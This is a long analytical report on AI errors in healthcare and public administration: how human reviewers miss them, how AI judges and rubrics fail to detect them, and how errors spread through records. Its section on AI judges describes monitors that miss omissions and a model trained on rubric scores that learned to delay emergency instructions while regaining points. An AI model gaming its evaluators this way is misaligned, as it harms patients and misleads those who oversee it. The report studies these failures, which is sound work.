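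The conclusion depends on the tripling and the halving, which are illustrative numbers. Naito also cites a study in which researchers who adopted LLMs increased their preprint output by 24% to 89%. Even with an 89% increase in output, halving the error rate would reduce total errors by about 5%.

The assumption about capacity is harder to judge. Naito expects submissions to grow by a percentage each year while the number of trained reviewers grows by a roughly constant amount. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. The argument fails if capacity can grow as fast as the workload, and Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis. AI tools might let reviewers keep up. Naito replies that someone would have to verify the tools' work too, but an agency could test a tool on a sample of cases instead of rechecking every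 result.

The argument also requires an open population of submitters, so Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its caseload. This exclusion is mostly right, since an AI scribe doesn't create more patients. But the number of AI outputs per patient can still grow, for example when a clinician who used to look up one question a day starts asking a chatbot ten.

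A higher total number of errors isn't always worse. If a clinic uses AI to treat three times as many patients and halves its rate of harmful errors, it injures 50% more patients, but each patient is safer and many people get care they would otherwise have gone without. A patent office flooded with speculative applications gets no comparable benefit from the extra volume.

### Errors that do not compound

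The formula for chains applies only when no later step can correct an earlier error, and often one can. Suppose 2% of discharge summaries wrongly continue a drug, but the specialist who stopped it has also written to the primary care physician. If physicians overlook 10% of these letters, independently of the errors in the summaries, only 0.2% of patients will keep getting the drug by mistake.

Errors can also cancel out in a total, as the housing estimate showed, but they may still hurt individuals. If a department overpays one family by £50 and underpays another by £50, its total spending is correct, but the second family is still £50 short.

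New evidence also corrects errors. A nurse who weighs the patient before every apixaban prescription replaces the wrong weight with a measured one. If each visit has a 50% chance of correcting an error, only about 3% of errors remain after five visits. But someone has to use the evidence. The UK tax authority sends the Department for Work and Pensions alerts about carers who may have earned too much. Sayce found that the department examined only about half of these alerts between 2019 and 2024, so many overpayments could keep growing even though the department had the evidence to stop them.

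## Why human reviewers miss AI errors

The calculations above used a single miss rate of 40% for every reviewer, but real miss rates depend heavily on the kind of error. Doctors in one emergency department missed 18% of the unsupported statements in AI-drafted discharge summaries and 73% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*). Reviewers miss errors partly because AI text reads equally well whether it is right or wrong, and because a proper check takes time. Their attention also drifts when errors are rare, the AI's answer influences their own, and everyone can assume that somebody else is checking.

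### Errors that read like correct text

A hesitant phrase or a muddled paragraph in a colleague's draft can warn a reader that the writer was unsure. LLMs usually write a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one, so the reader gets no such warning. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible that this fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that tested the idea directly.

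A trial of discharge summaries gives some idea of which errors reviewers notice. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to a conventional summary or one drafted by an LLM. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts in the analysis. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the LLM had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just examined the child will probably notice a statement about something that didn't happen. A wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like routine tidying, and to catch it the doctor has to remember the original shorthand or look it up.

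The numbers are small, but the difference between the two kinds of error is too large to attribute to chance. Yesil also reports that assessors rated no discrepancy in the final records, AI-drafted or conventional, as seriously consequential. With only 58 AI drafts, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%.

An experiment outside medicine tested AI errors that are close to the right answer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires people who report an illegal post to explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report posts through a mock social media site, using categories from German criminal law. One group had no AI help, another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help received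 correct help on one illegal post and faulty help on another. Some of the faulty help was a near miss, such as suggesting the provision on incitement when the post was hate speech, and some suggested a provision that was too broad or irrelevant.

When the AI's help was faulty, people who saw arguments for and against several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer, especially when the AI's error was a near miss or too broad. The single suggestion saved time when it was correct, but its rationale did not help people write better reasons and sometimes led them to write worse ones. The participants were acting as ordinary users, but an official choosing between two similar benefit rules has much the same task.

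Citations should help reviewers catch errors, because reviewers can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

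The citations helped much less when the LLM was wrong and the physician had been right. When physicians judged that none of the sources supported the LLM, they kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk of citing sources. But physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier both to see support for the LLM's and to switch, which could explain part of the difference.

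### The time a proper check takes

AI drafting saves time only if reviewing a draft is quicker than writing one. Suppose a reply to a patient takes three minutes to write, and an AI draft takes two minutes to check against the record. A doctor with 30 messages saves half an hour by checking the drafts properly, and would save another 50 minutes by glancing at each one for 20 seconds instead.

Many clinicians deal with the burden by ignoring the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that an AI tool drafted. The tool wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that Dartmouth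 researchers analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to the editing. A clinician who ignores a bad draft avoids its errors, but a hospital that bought the tool to save time may press staff to use more drafts.

One pathology experiment suggests that time pressure may make reviewers' errors larger when they follow wrong AI advice, without making them follow it more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The important question was whether it was above or below 25%. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and the rate was similar with and without time pressure. Their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure, but with so few cases, this is only suggestive.

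### Rare errors and attention

Reviewers have other work to do, and they tend to shift their attention away from whatever seldom goes wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who explained automation bias this way after comparing studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The habit is sensible on the whole, but it makes reviewers least attentive to the tools that have worked well for them.

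Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

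At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted these reviews as successes. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI tool.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. They may be right, but all the physicians saw the same mix of drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors if errors had been more common.

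The operations researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying reviewers to stay alert also becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose an employer can't see whether a reviewer has checked an output, and can only withhold a bonus when an error gets through. Let w be the bonus per output, c the cost to the reviewer of checking, p the share of outputs that are wrong, and d the share of errors that checking catches. Checking lowers the reviewer's chance of losing the bonus by p × d, so it is worth the effort only if w is at least c / (p × d). If a check costs £1 of effort and catches half of all errors, the bonus must be £20 per output when 10% of outputs are wrong and £200 when 1% are. At the lower error rate, each check also prevents only a tenth as many errors on average.

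The price rises this steeply only because the employer sees just the errors that get past review. An employer who secretly adds known errors to the work, and pays reviewers for each one they catch, can keep the reward steady however good the AI becomes. But the reviewers then spend some of their time on planted errors, and somebody has to make sure that none of them reaches a patient or a minister.

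### The AI's answer as a starting point

A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before forming a view tends to start from that answer and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it.

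The absence of a warning can mislead as well. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Someone reading an AI-drafted summary might miss an omission in the same way, by assuming there was nothing else to find.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated from 0 to 10 their concern that each of ten patients would need emergency care. They had no AI help, an AI prediction, AI notes on the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100%. The university's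 account does not explain the scale behind these percentages, but a drop of more than 100% probably means participants were more worried about stable patients than about patients in danger.

The notes on the data were meant to help participants spot bad predictions, and in some cases the notes plainly did not support the prediction. But the notes made almost no difference, and participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

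Wrong advice from humans misleads people too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell about equally. Anchoring alone is therefore no reason to prefer a colleague's advice to an AI system's. But an AI tool can advise on every case all day, which few colleagues can do.

### Who is supposed to check

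A doctor who signs an AI draft may assume that the hospital tested the tool, while the hospital relies on the doctor to read the draft. The vendor can point to its instructions, which require a clinician to review every output. Each position is reasonable by itself, but together they can leave nobody looking for errors. The number of errors missed this way is unknown. The experiments above can't measure it because they tested individual reviewers rather than whole institutions.

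According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis warning tool, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not have worked out those rates themselves. The hospitals could have, but each may have taken the tool's wide use as a sign that it worked.

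Legal responsibility is still unclear. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor.

### A trial with AI-trained physicians

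Training is an obvious remedy, and a group led by Ihsan Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested how well physicians with AI training resist wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional sources, or both.

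Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, NEJM Clinician reports.

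Three physicians who did not know each participant's group graded the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the recommended next steps. Participating physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

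These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations. If both groups scored the same on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on their own cases by about 28 points and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by about 37 percentage points. The effect on those cases would be smaller if the errors also lowered scores on the other three by making physicians distrust ChatGPT's good advice. Physicians who never consulted ChatGPT could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

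The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. ChatGPT's help presumably accounted for some of the 84.9%, so the 14-point difference probably overstates how much the wrong advice hurt physicians' performance compared with working alone. As Sánchez points out, the trial also had no untrained group. The 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, but may have reduced it.

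### Warnings about particular outputs

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried a more specific remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged assessments by three LLMs from different model families.

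Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone in the trial had already had AI training, so warnings about specific outputs seem to help more than general advice to be careful. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since a gain of 1.4 points would barely justify the effort, while a gain of 13.9 would offset nearly all of the fall in the first trial. The physicians received both kinds of warning together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark figure helped.

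The colours may work less well on ordinary errors. The researchers wrote the planted errors, and three other LLMs may detect these more easily than mistakes that LLMs tend to make. If the three LLMs make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees green for a wrong diagnosis. A wrong colour could also be hard to overrule, given how closely the Ohio State participants followed a red bar.

### From planted errors to ordinary work

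| Experiment | AI outputs with an error | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Economics, on replies to patients | 4 of 18 | At least 65% missed each error |
| Sánchez, on mammograms | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | Rated 20% to 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| Qazi's first trial | 3 of 6 | Scored 14 points lower across all six cases |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 1 in 8 | Abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the LLM was wrong |
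| Yesil, on discharge summaries | At least 44 errors in 58 drafts | Missed 4 of 22 unsupported statements and 16 of 22 wrong abbreviations |

Experiments with many planted errors show that reviewers can be misled, but not how often this happens at work. When half of the recommendations are wrong, a physician may become suspicious and check more carefully than usual, which would make the measured miss rate too low. But a written case has no patient or colleague to question, and a mistake hurts nobody, so participants may take less care than they would in a clinic. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

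The overall loss also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If wrong advice lowers scores by 28 points and 2% of the advice is wrong, the average score falls by only about half a point. Correct advice in the other 98% could easily offset that. The physicians in the dermatology experiment gained far more than they lost, even though the LLM was wrong on about one question in eight.

Some reviewers who agree with a wrong output would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' diagnoses matched the AI system's wrong suggestions in 56.9% of cases when they saw the suggestions and 40.4% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using the 56.9% as a measure of automation bias would count many errors that physicians would have made without the AI.

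Studies use different denominators, which makes their results look more different than they are. The pathology experiment's 7% is a share of all AI-supported assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the dermatologists' rate would be 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%, which is the better figure for estimating how many decisions will be made worse. Their rate is 35% when only cases in which the physician was right and the LLM wrong are counted, and this figure is better for estimating how a review chain will handle errors. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying how often doctors adopt harmful advice in real consultations, as they have in Kenyan clinics.

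### When the clinician steers the AI

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. A clinician who tells an LLM what they suspect before asking for its view makes its opinion less independent. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight LLMs, all since superseded. Each LLM analysed each case first without a clinician's input, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

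When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the LLMs included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. When an expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, the LLMs included it 20.4 points more often, though probably in part because they copied it.

The LLMs also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the misleading next steps that clinicians judged could cause death. Not every match means the clinician's plan influenced the LLM, because an LLM may propose the same step without seeing the plan. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11% to 39% of the harmful steps, depending on severity, but seeing the clinician's plan raised its overlap with harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point.

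Some precautions worked. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that an LLM repeated in more than half of the runs, which cut the average repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. In the three LLMs they tested, telling the LLM that the clinician was uncertain also recovered the accuracy lost to a misleading list and kept the benefit of a good one.

An easier precaution is for clinicians to ask the LLM for a diagnosis before telling it their own. Otherwise, the LLM may agree with a clinician's wrong diagnosis and the clinician may take this as confirmation, an extreme case of correlated misses. Writing down a diagnosis before looking at the LLM's can also protect clinicians' judgement, but only partly. The physicians in the dermatology experiment had all recorded an answer first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when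 the LLM was wrong.

### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs when the AI is wrong. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

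The study was not randomised, so the fall may have other explanations. Detection may already have been declining, or the season may have differed. The patients examined without the software may also have differed from those examined before the centres had it. Six months of data can't show whether a loss of skill would last. The fall persisted after statistical adjustment, but Sánchez treats it as an early signal and found no other direct evidence of skill loss. It is unclear whether the same thing happens to doctors who check notes or officials who check reports.

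Even if the loss is real, the software's benefit may outweigh it. In a randomised trial of similar software, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't, a gain more than twice as large as the Polish loss. But endoscopists still have to find growths unaided when the software is unavailable or fails to mark one.

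## Using AI to check AI

An AI reviewer can read far more than people can, and it doesn't get bored. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. Checking by hand is slow. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared 13,290 statements from hospital summaries with the patients' records. Three clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that pace, one clinician would need over an hour to check a note with 30 statements. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), LLMs graded more than 13,000 medical answers for $723, or about five cents each.

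### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a model that grades another system's output. It compares the output with a source, such as a transcript or patient record, or with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output should meet. It returns a verdict, such as a pass, a score or a list of suspected errors. The software around it then accepts the output, sends it back for revision or escalates it to a person. A revision can add new errors, and the software can't escalate an error that the judge doesn't detect.

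Chung and colleagues' system, VeriFact, splits a summary into single statements and searches the patient's record for the facts most relevant to each. An LLM then decides whether those facts support the statement. According to one AI-written summary, a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The reason in the nursing notes was a procedure, and VeriFact marked the statement as unsupported.

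### Thirteen kinds of planted error

Farrow and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested whether rubric-based grading detects serious medical mistakes. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from three benchmarks that came with their own rubrics. Another model inserted a single error into a copy of each answer and left the rest almost unchanged. Software checked the size of the edit, and an LLM checked that the error was of the intended type and could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or management. An AI judge then scored the original and the altered answer separately.

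Most pairs tied. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, 57.7% of pairs tied, while the original scored higher in 31.1% and lower in 11.2%. On HealthBench Professional, which consists of clinicians' own queries, 89.2% tied. Its rubrics averaged about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven on HealthBench, so fewer of them covered the altered fact.

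Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. This figure measures potential harm. It doesn't describe LLM errors in general, because these errors had already passed a filter for potential harm.

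| Planted error | Reviews judging that it could change care | HealthBench pairs in which the original scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 73% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% |
| Unsafe drug for this patient | 94% | 57% |
| Too much urgency | 72% | 47% |
| Omission | 94% | 34% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 20% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 19% |
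| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 19% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 18% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 100% | 16% |
| Failure to seek information | 56% | 0% (6 pairs) |

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold thought it could change care, but answers rarely lost marks for these errors under the rubrics. Even the low figures in the last column overstate detection. The answer with the wrong dose scored higher than the original in about 12% of pairs. A wrong dose should not raise a score, so some of the differences in both directions are probably noise.

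A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer must recommend emergency care, so an answer that tells the patient to wait fails a criterion. But the physician can't write a criterion for every number an answer might contain. In one of the paper's examples, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe version. Ties were the most common result with the main grader, GPT-4.1, which is an old model, and with two newer graders.

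These rubrics were designed to rank AI systems, and a check designed to find errors should do better. Farrow and colleagues tried two such checks. The first added a rubric criterion for each type of planted error, and the judge then detected 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. The second check looked up each claim with a search engine. In 380 pairs that had tied, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals. Even so, a hospital using this check would need a person to review more than half of the outputs that looked sound.

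### Missing facts

The rubrics in that study detected several kinds of error poorly, including omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested omissions more directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their scribe census. They built pairs of clinical notes that were identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered, and counted how often eight versions of an LLM judge scored the flawed note lower than the intact one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The judges' results ranged from 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and from 50% to 63% for missing ones.

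In practice, an AI judge has no complete version of the same note to compare against. Among the versions of the judge that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than invented statements. A judge can check an invented statement by looking for support in the transcript. To find an omission, it has to work out which facts in the transcript mattered and then look for each of them in the note, although its instructions only ask whether anything important is missing. The same difficulty arises with the housing-subsidy report. A judge can confirm that every cited study exists and supports the text, but to notice that the report ignores an important study, it needs to know which studies to look for.

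Rewording the instructions and polling the judge eight times helped little. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A version that did this in separate steps found 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A version that did it all in one call found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes leave out an important fact, a rate close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found in the census. The single call would find about 55 of them, miss 95 and wrongly flag 53 complete notes. Both versions also performed poorly when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note, such as when an allergy appears in the narrative but not in the allergy list.

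Some of the weakness comes from limiting the judges' computation. The eight versions had no budget for extended reasoning, and the single call became useful only with one. A judge from another model family found about 20% of omissions, with false alarms below 4%, without listing the facts first. Judges that use more computation may therefore do better. Composo is Fox and colleagues' company, and the judge in its own product scored only 52% on omissions, so the main result does little to promote the company.

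Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In the experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but missed most of both. A hospital could reasonably have software check the statements in a note and ask the clinician to concentrate on what is missing.

### Selection by a judge

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* points out that developers use AI judges' scores to choose between prompts or to train a model, and that hospital committees may consult them when choosing a tool. A judge that only reports errors leaves the AI tool unchanged, but Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge whose scores are used in these ways becomes part of the intervention. Their example is an AI scribe that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's rubric doesn't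 cover follow-up instructions, the note passes. If the developers then keep the highest-scoring prompt, the omission may become more common.

Suppose an AI judge finds 90% of fabrications but only 10% of omissions, and a developer uses it to compare two prompts on 1,000 consultations. Prompt B produces shorter notes, with fewer fabrications but more omissions.

| Errors per 1,000 notes | Prompt A | Prompt B |
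|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 40 | 10 |
| Omissions | 40 | 100 |
| Found by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Missed by the judge | 40 | 91 |

The developer chooses prompt B because it seems to halve the number of errors, but the true total rises from 80 to 110. Correcting everything the judge finds would leave 91 errors with prompt B, compared with 40 with prompt A. The judge's miss rate rises from 50% to 83%, although the judge hasn't changed. A hospital that validated the judge on notes from prompt A would be far too confident in it after the switch.

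Selection is risky when a prompt reduces the errors the judge can detect but adds errors it can't, and a developer who tries hundreds of prompts is more likely to find one like this. Selection doesn't do this damage when the better prompt reduces both kinds of error, as a generally more capable model might.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in training. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which judges with a medical rubric preferred a model trained on rubric scores, but judges without a rubric rated its answers as less factually correct. In another study, a model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding extra advice, and its answers became less appropriate than those of the untrained model. Neither study measured harm to patients. The method can work, since other clinical models trained on judges'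 scores have improved on benchmarks.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the one it would replace, using cases not used in development. The assessors should not know which system wrote each output or how the judge scored it. This is more work than rerunning the judge, but in the example above, a clinician reading a few dozen notes from each prompt would probably notice the extra omissions.

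### Models that make the same mistakes

Adding a judge from a different company may not cover the first one's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs' mistakes in two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set, where chance would give 33%, and 42% in the other, where chance would give 13%. These figures don't show how often both models were wrong.

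More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Part of the reason may be that strong models fail mainly on questions with one very plausible wrong answer, or on questions where the answer key is wrong. An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the system it grades will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company.

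*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine LLMs from seven model families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)), and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

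The panel did no better than its best member, although a hospital may not know in advance which member that is. The task also probably exaggerates the problem. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues reported a similar limit for pairs of models judging true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The researchers also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test can't detect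 the most convincing errors, in which both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

Checking an AI with a different type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper kind of grading model from another vendor, and the LLMs also made nearly all of the errors that the grading model made with confidence. Some of these errors may reflect unwritten conventions among the human raters, which no software could have taken into account.

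### Checks that agree with clinicians

AI judges do much better when they have a reliable source and a specific question. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final consensus on up to 92.7% of statements, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. The comparison favours VeriFact a little, because a consensus is less erratic than one colleague's opinion, but it still suggests that software can compare a statement with a patient's record about as well as a clinician can. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes an AI judge that caught subtle errors human reviewers had missed, such as including drugs that are not for asthma.

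However, high agreement can hide the errors that matter, because most statements are correct. If five of 100 notes are unsafe and an AI judge passes all 100, it agrees with clinicians on 95% of the notes but misses all five unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of advice on children's care in which AI judges matched physicians' safety ratings reasonably well when scoring on a scale, but when asked to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the unsafe ones.

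Clinicians can make omissions easier to find by listing the facts a summary must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, physicians chose the key facts for each hospital case, and several LLMs voted on whether a summary included them. After correcting for chance, agreement with the majority view of seven physicians was 81% for the LLM vote and 67% for a single expert. The physicians still did the hardest part, which was deciding what mattered, but choosing a few facts takes less time than checking a whole summary.

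Using several models together can also help, despite their shared errors. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* found that when more LLMs checked claims about cancer research, they wrongly accepted a smaller share of the unsupported ones. Agreement with human experts was highest when a claim was accepted only if at least four of five LLMs accepted it. Wu and colleagues found that some teams of models gave advice with less potential for harm than single models did.

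A hospital can estimate how many notes with serious errors its AI judge misses by having clinicians check a random sample of the notes it passed, without telling them the judge's verdict. Reviewing only the notes the judge flagged would reveal none of these. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 notes, and clinicians find serious errors in four of the 100 they check. The best estimate is that 36 of the 900 contain a serious error, but because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 14 to 88.

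## Errors that stay in records and are read again

Once a clinician signs an AI draft, later readers see an ordinary entry under a colleague's name. They usually can't tell which sentences the clinician checked, or whether an AI system wrote any of them. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes how a wrong detail in the chart gains "an aura of legitimacy" because later clinicians may assume that someone has verified it.

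Copying adds to this authority. In an example from *Beware of silent mistakes of ambient scribes*, in Alberta Doctors' Digest, a patient sees a family doctor about right knee pain, and the AI scribe records the left knee. The mistake then passes into an X-ray request and a referral to a surgeon. Three documents now name the left knee because of one mistake. The surgeon will probably notice when the patient points to the other knee. An invented allergy is harder to catch, because a physical examination won't reveal the error.

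### How an entry loses its doubts

Clinicians often think aloud, and a note may record an idea they dropped. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation from Fox and colleagues' census in which the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace. The scribe recorded that the splint had been applied.

Warnings can also get lost when information is copied from one record to another. In Avant's *AI scribes in practice*, a doctor describes a letter that had lost the "not" from "does not have epilepsy". The letter ended with the words "dictated not sighted", meaning that nobody had read it before it was sent. The first recipient can see this warning, but anyone who copies "epilepsy" into the patient's list of conditions will probably not copy the warning too.

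An AI system may also misread a doubt that the doctor expressed clearly. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, give the example of a doctor who mentions that a cancer is unlikely to have returned only because the patient has asked about it many times. An AI system may infer that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence and list it as a possible diagnosis. They call this a diagnostic overcall, an unsupported possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out.

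### An experiment with 300 hospital records

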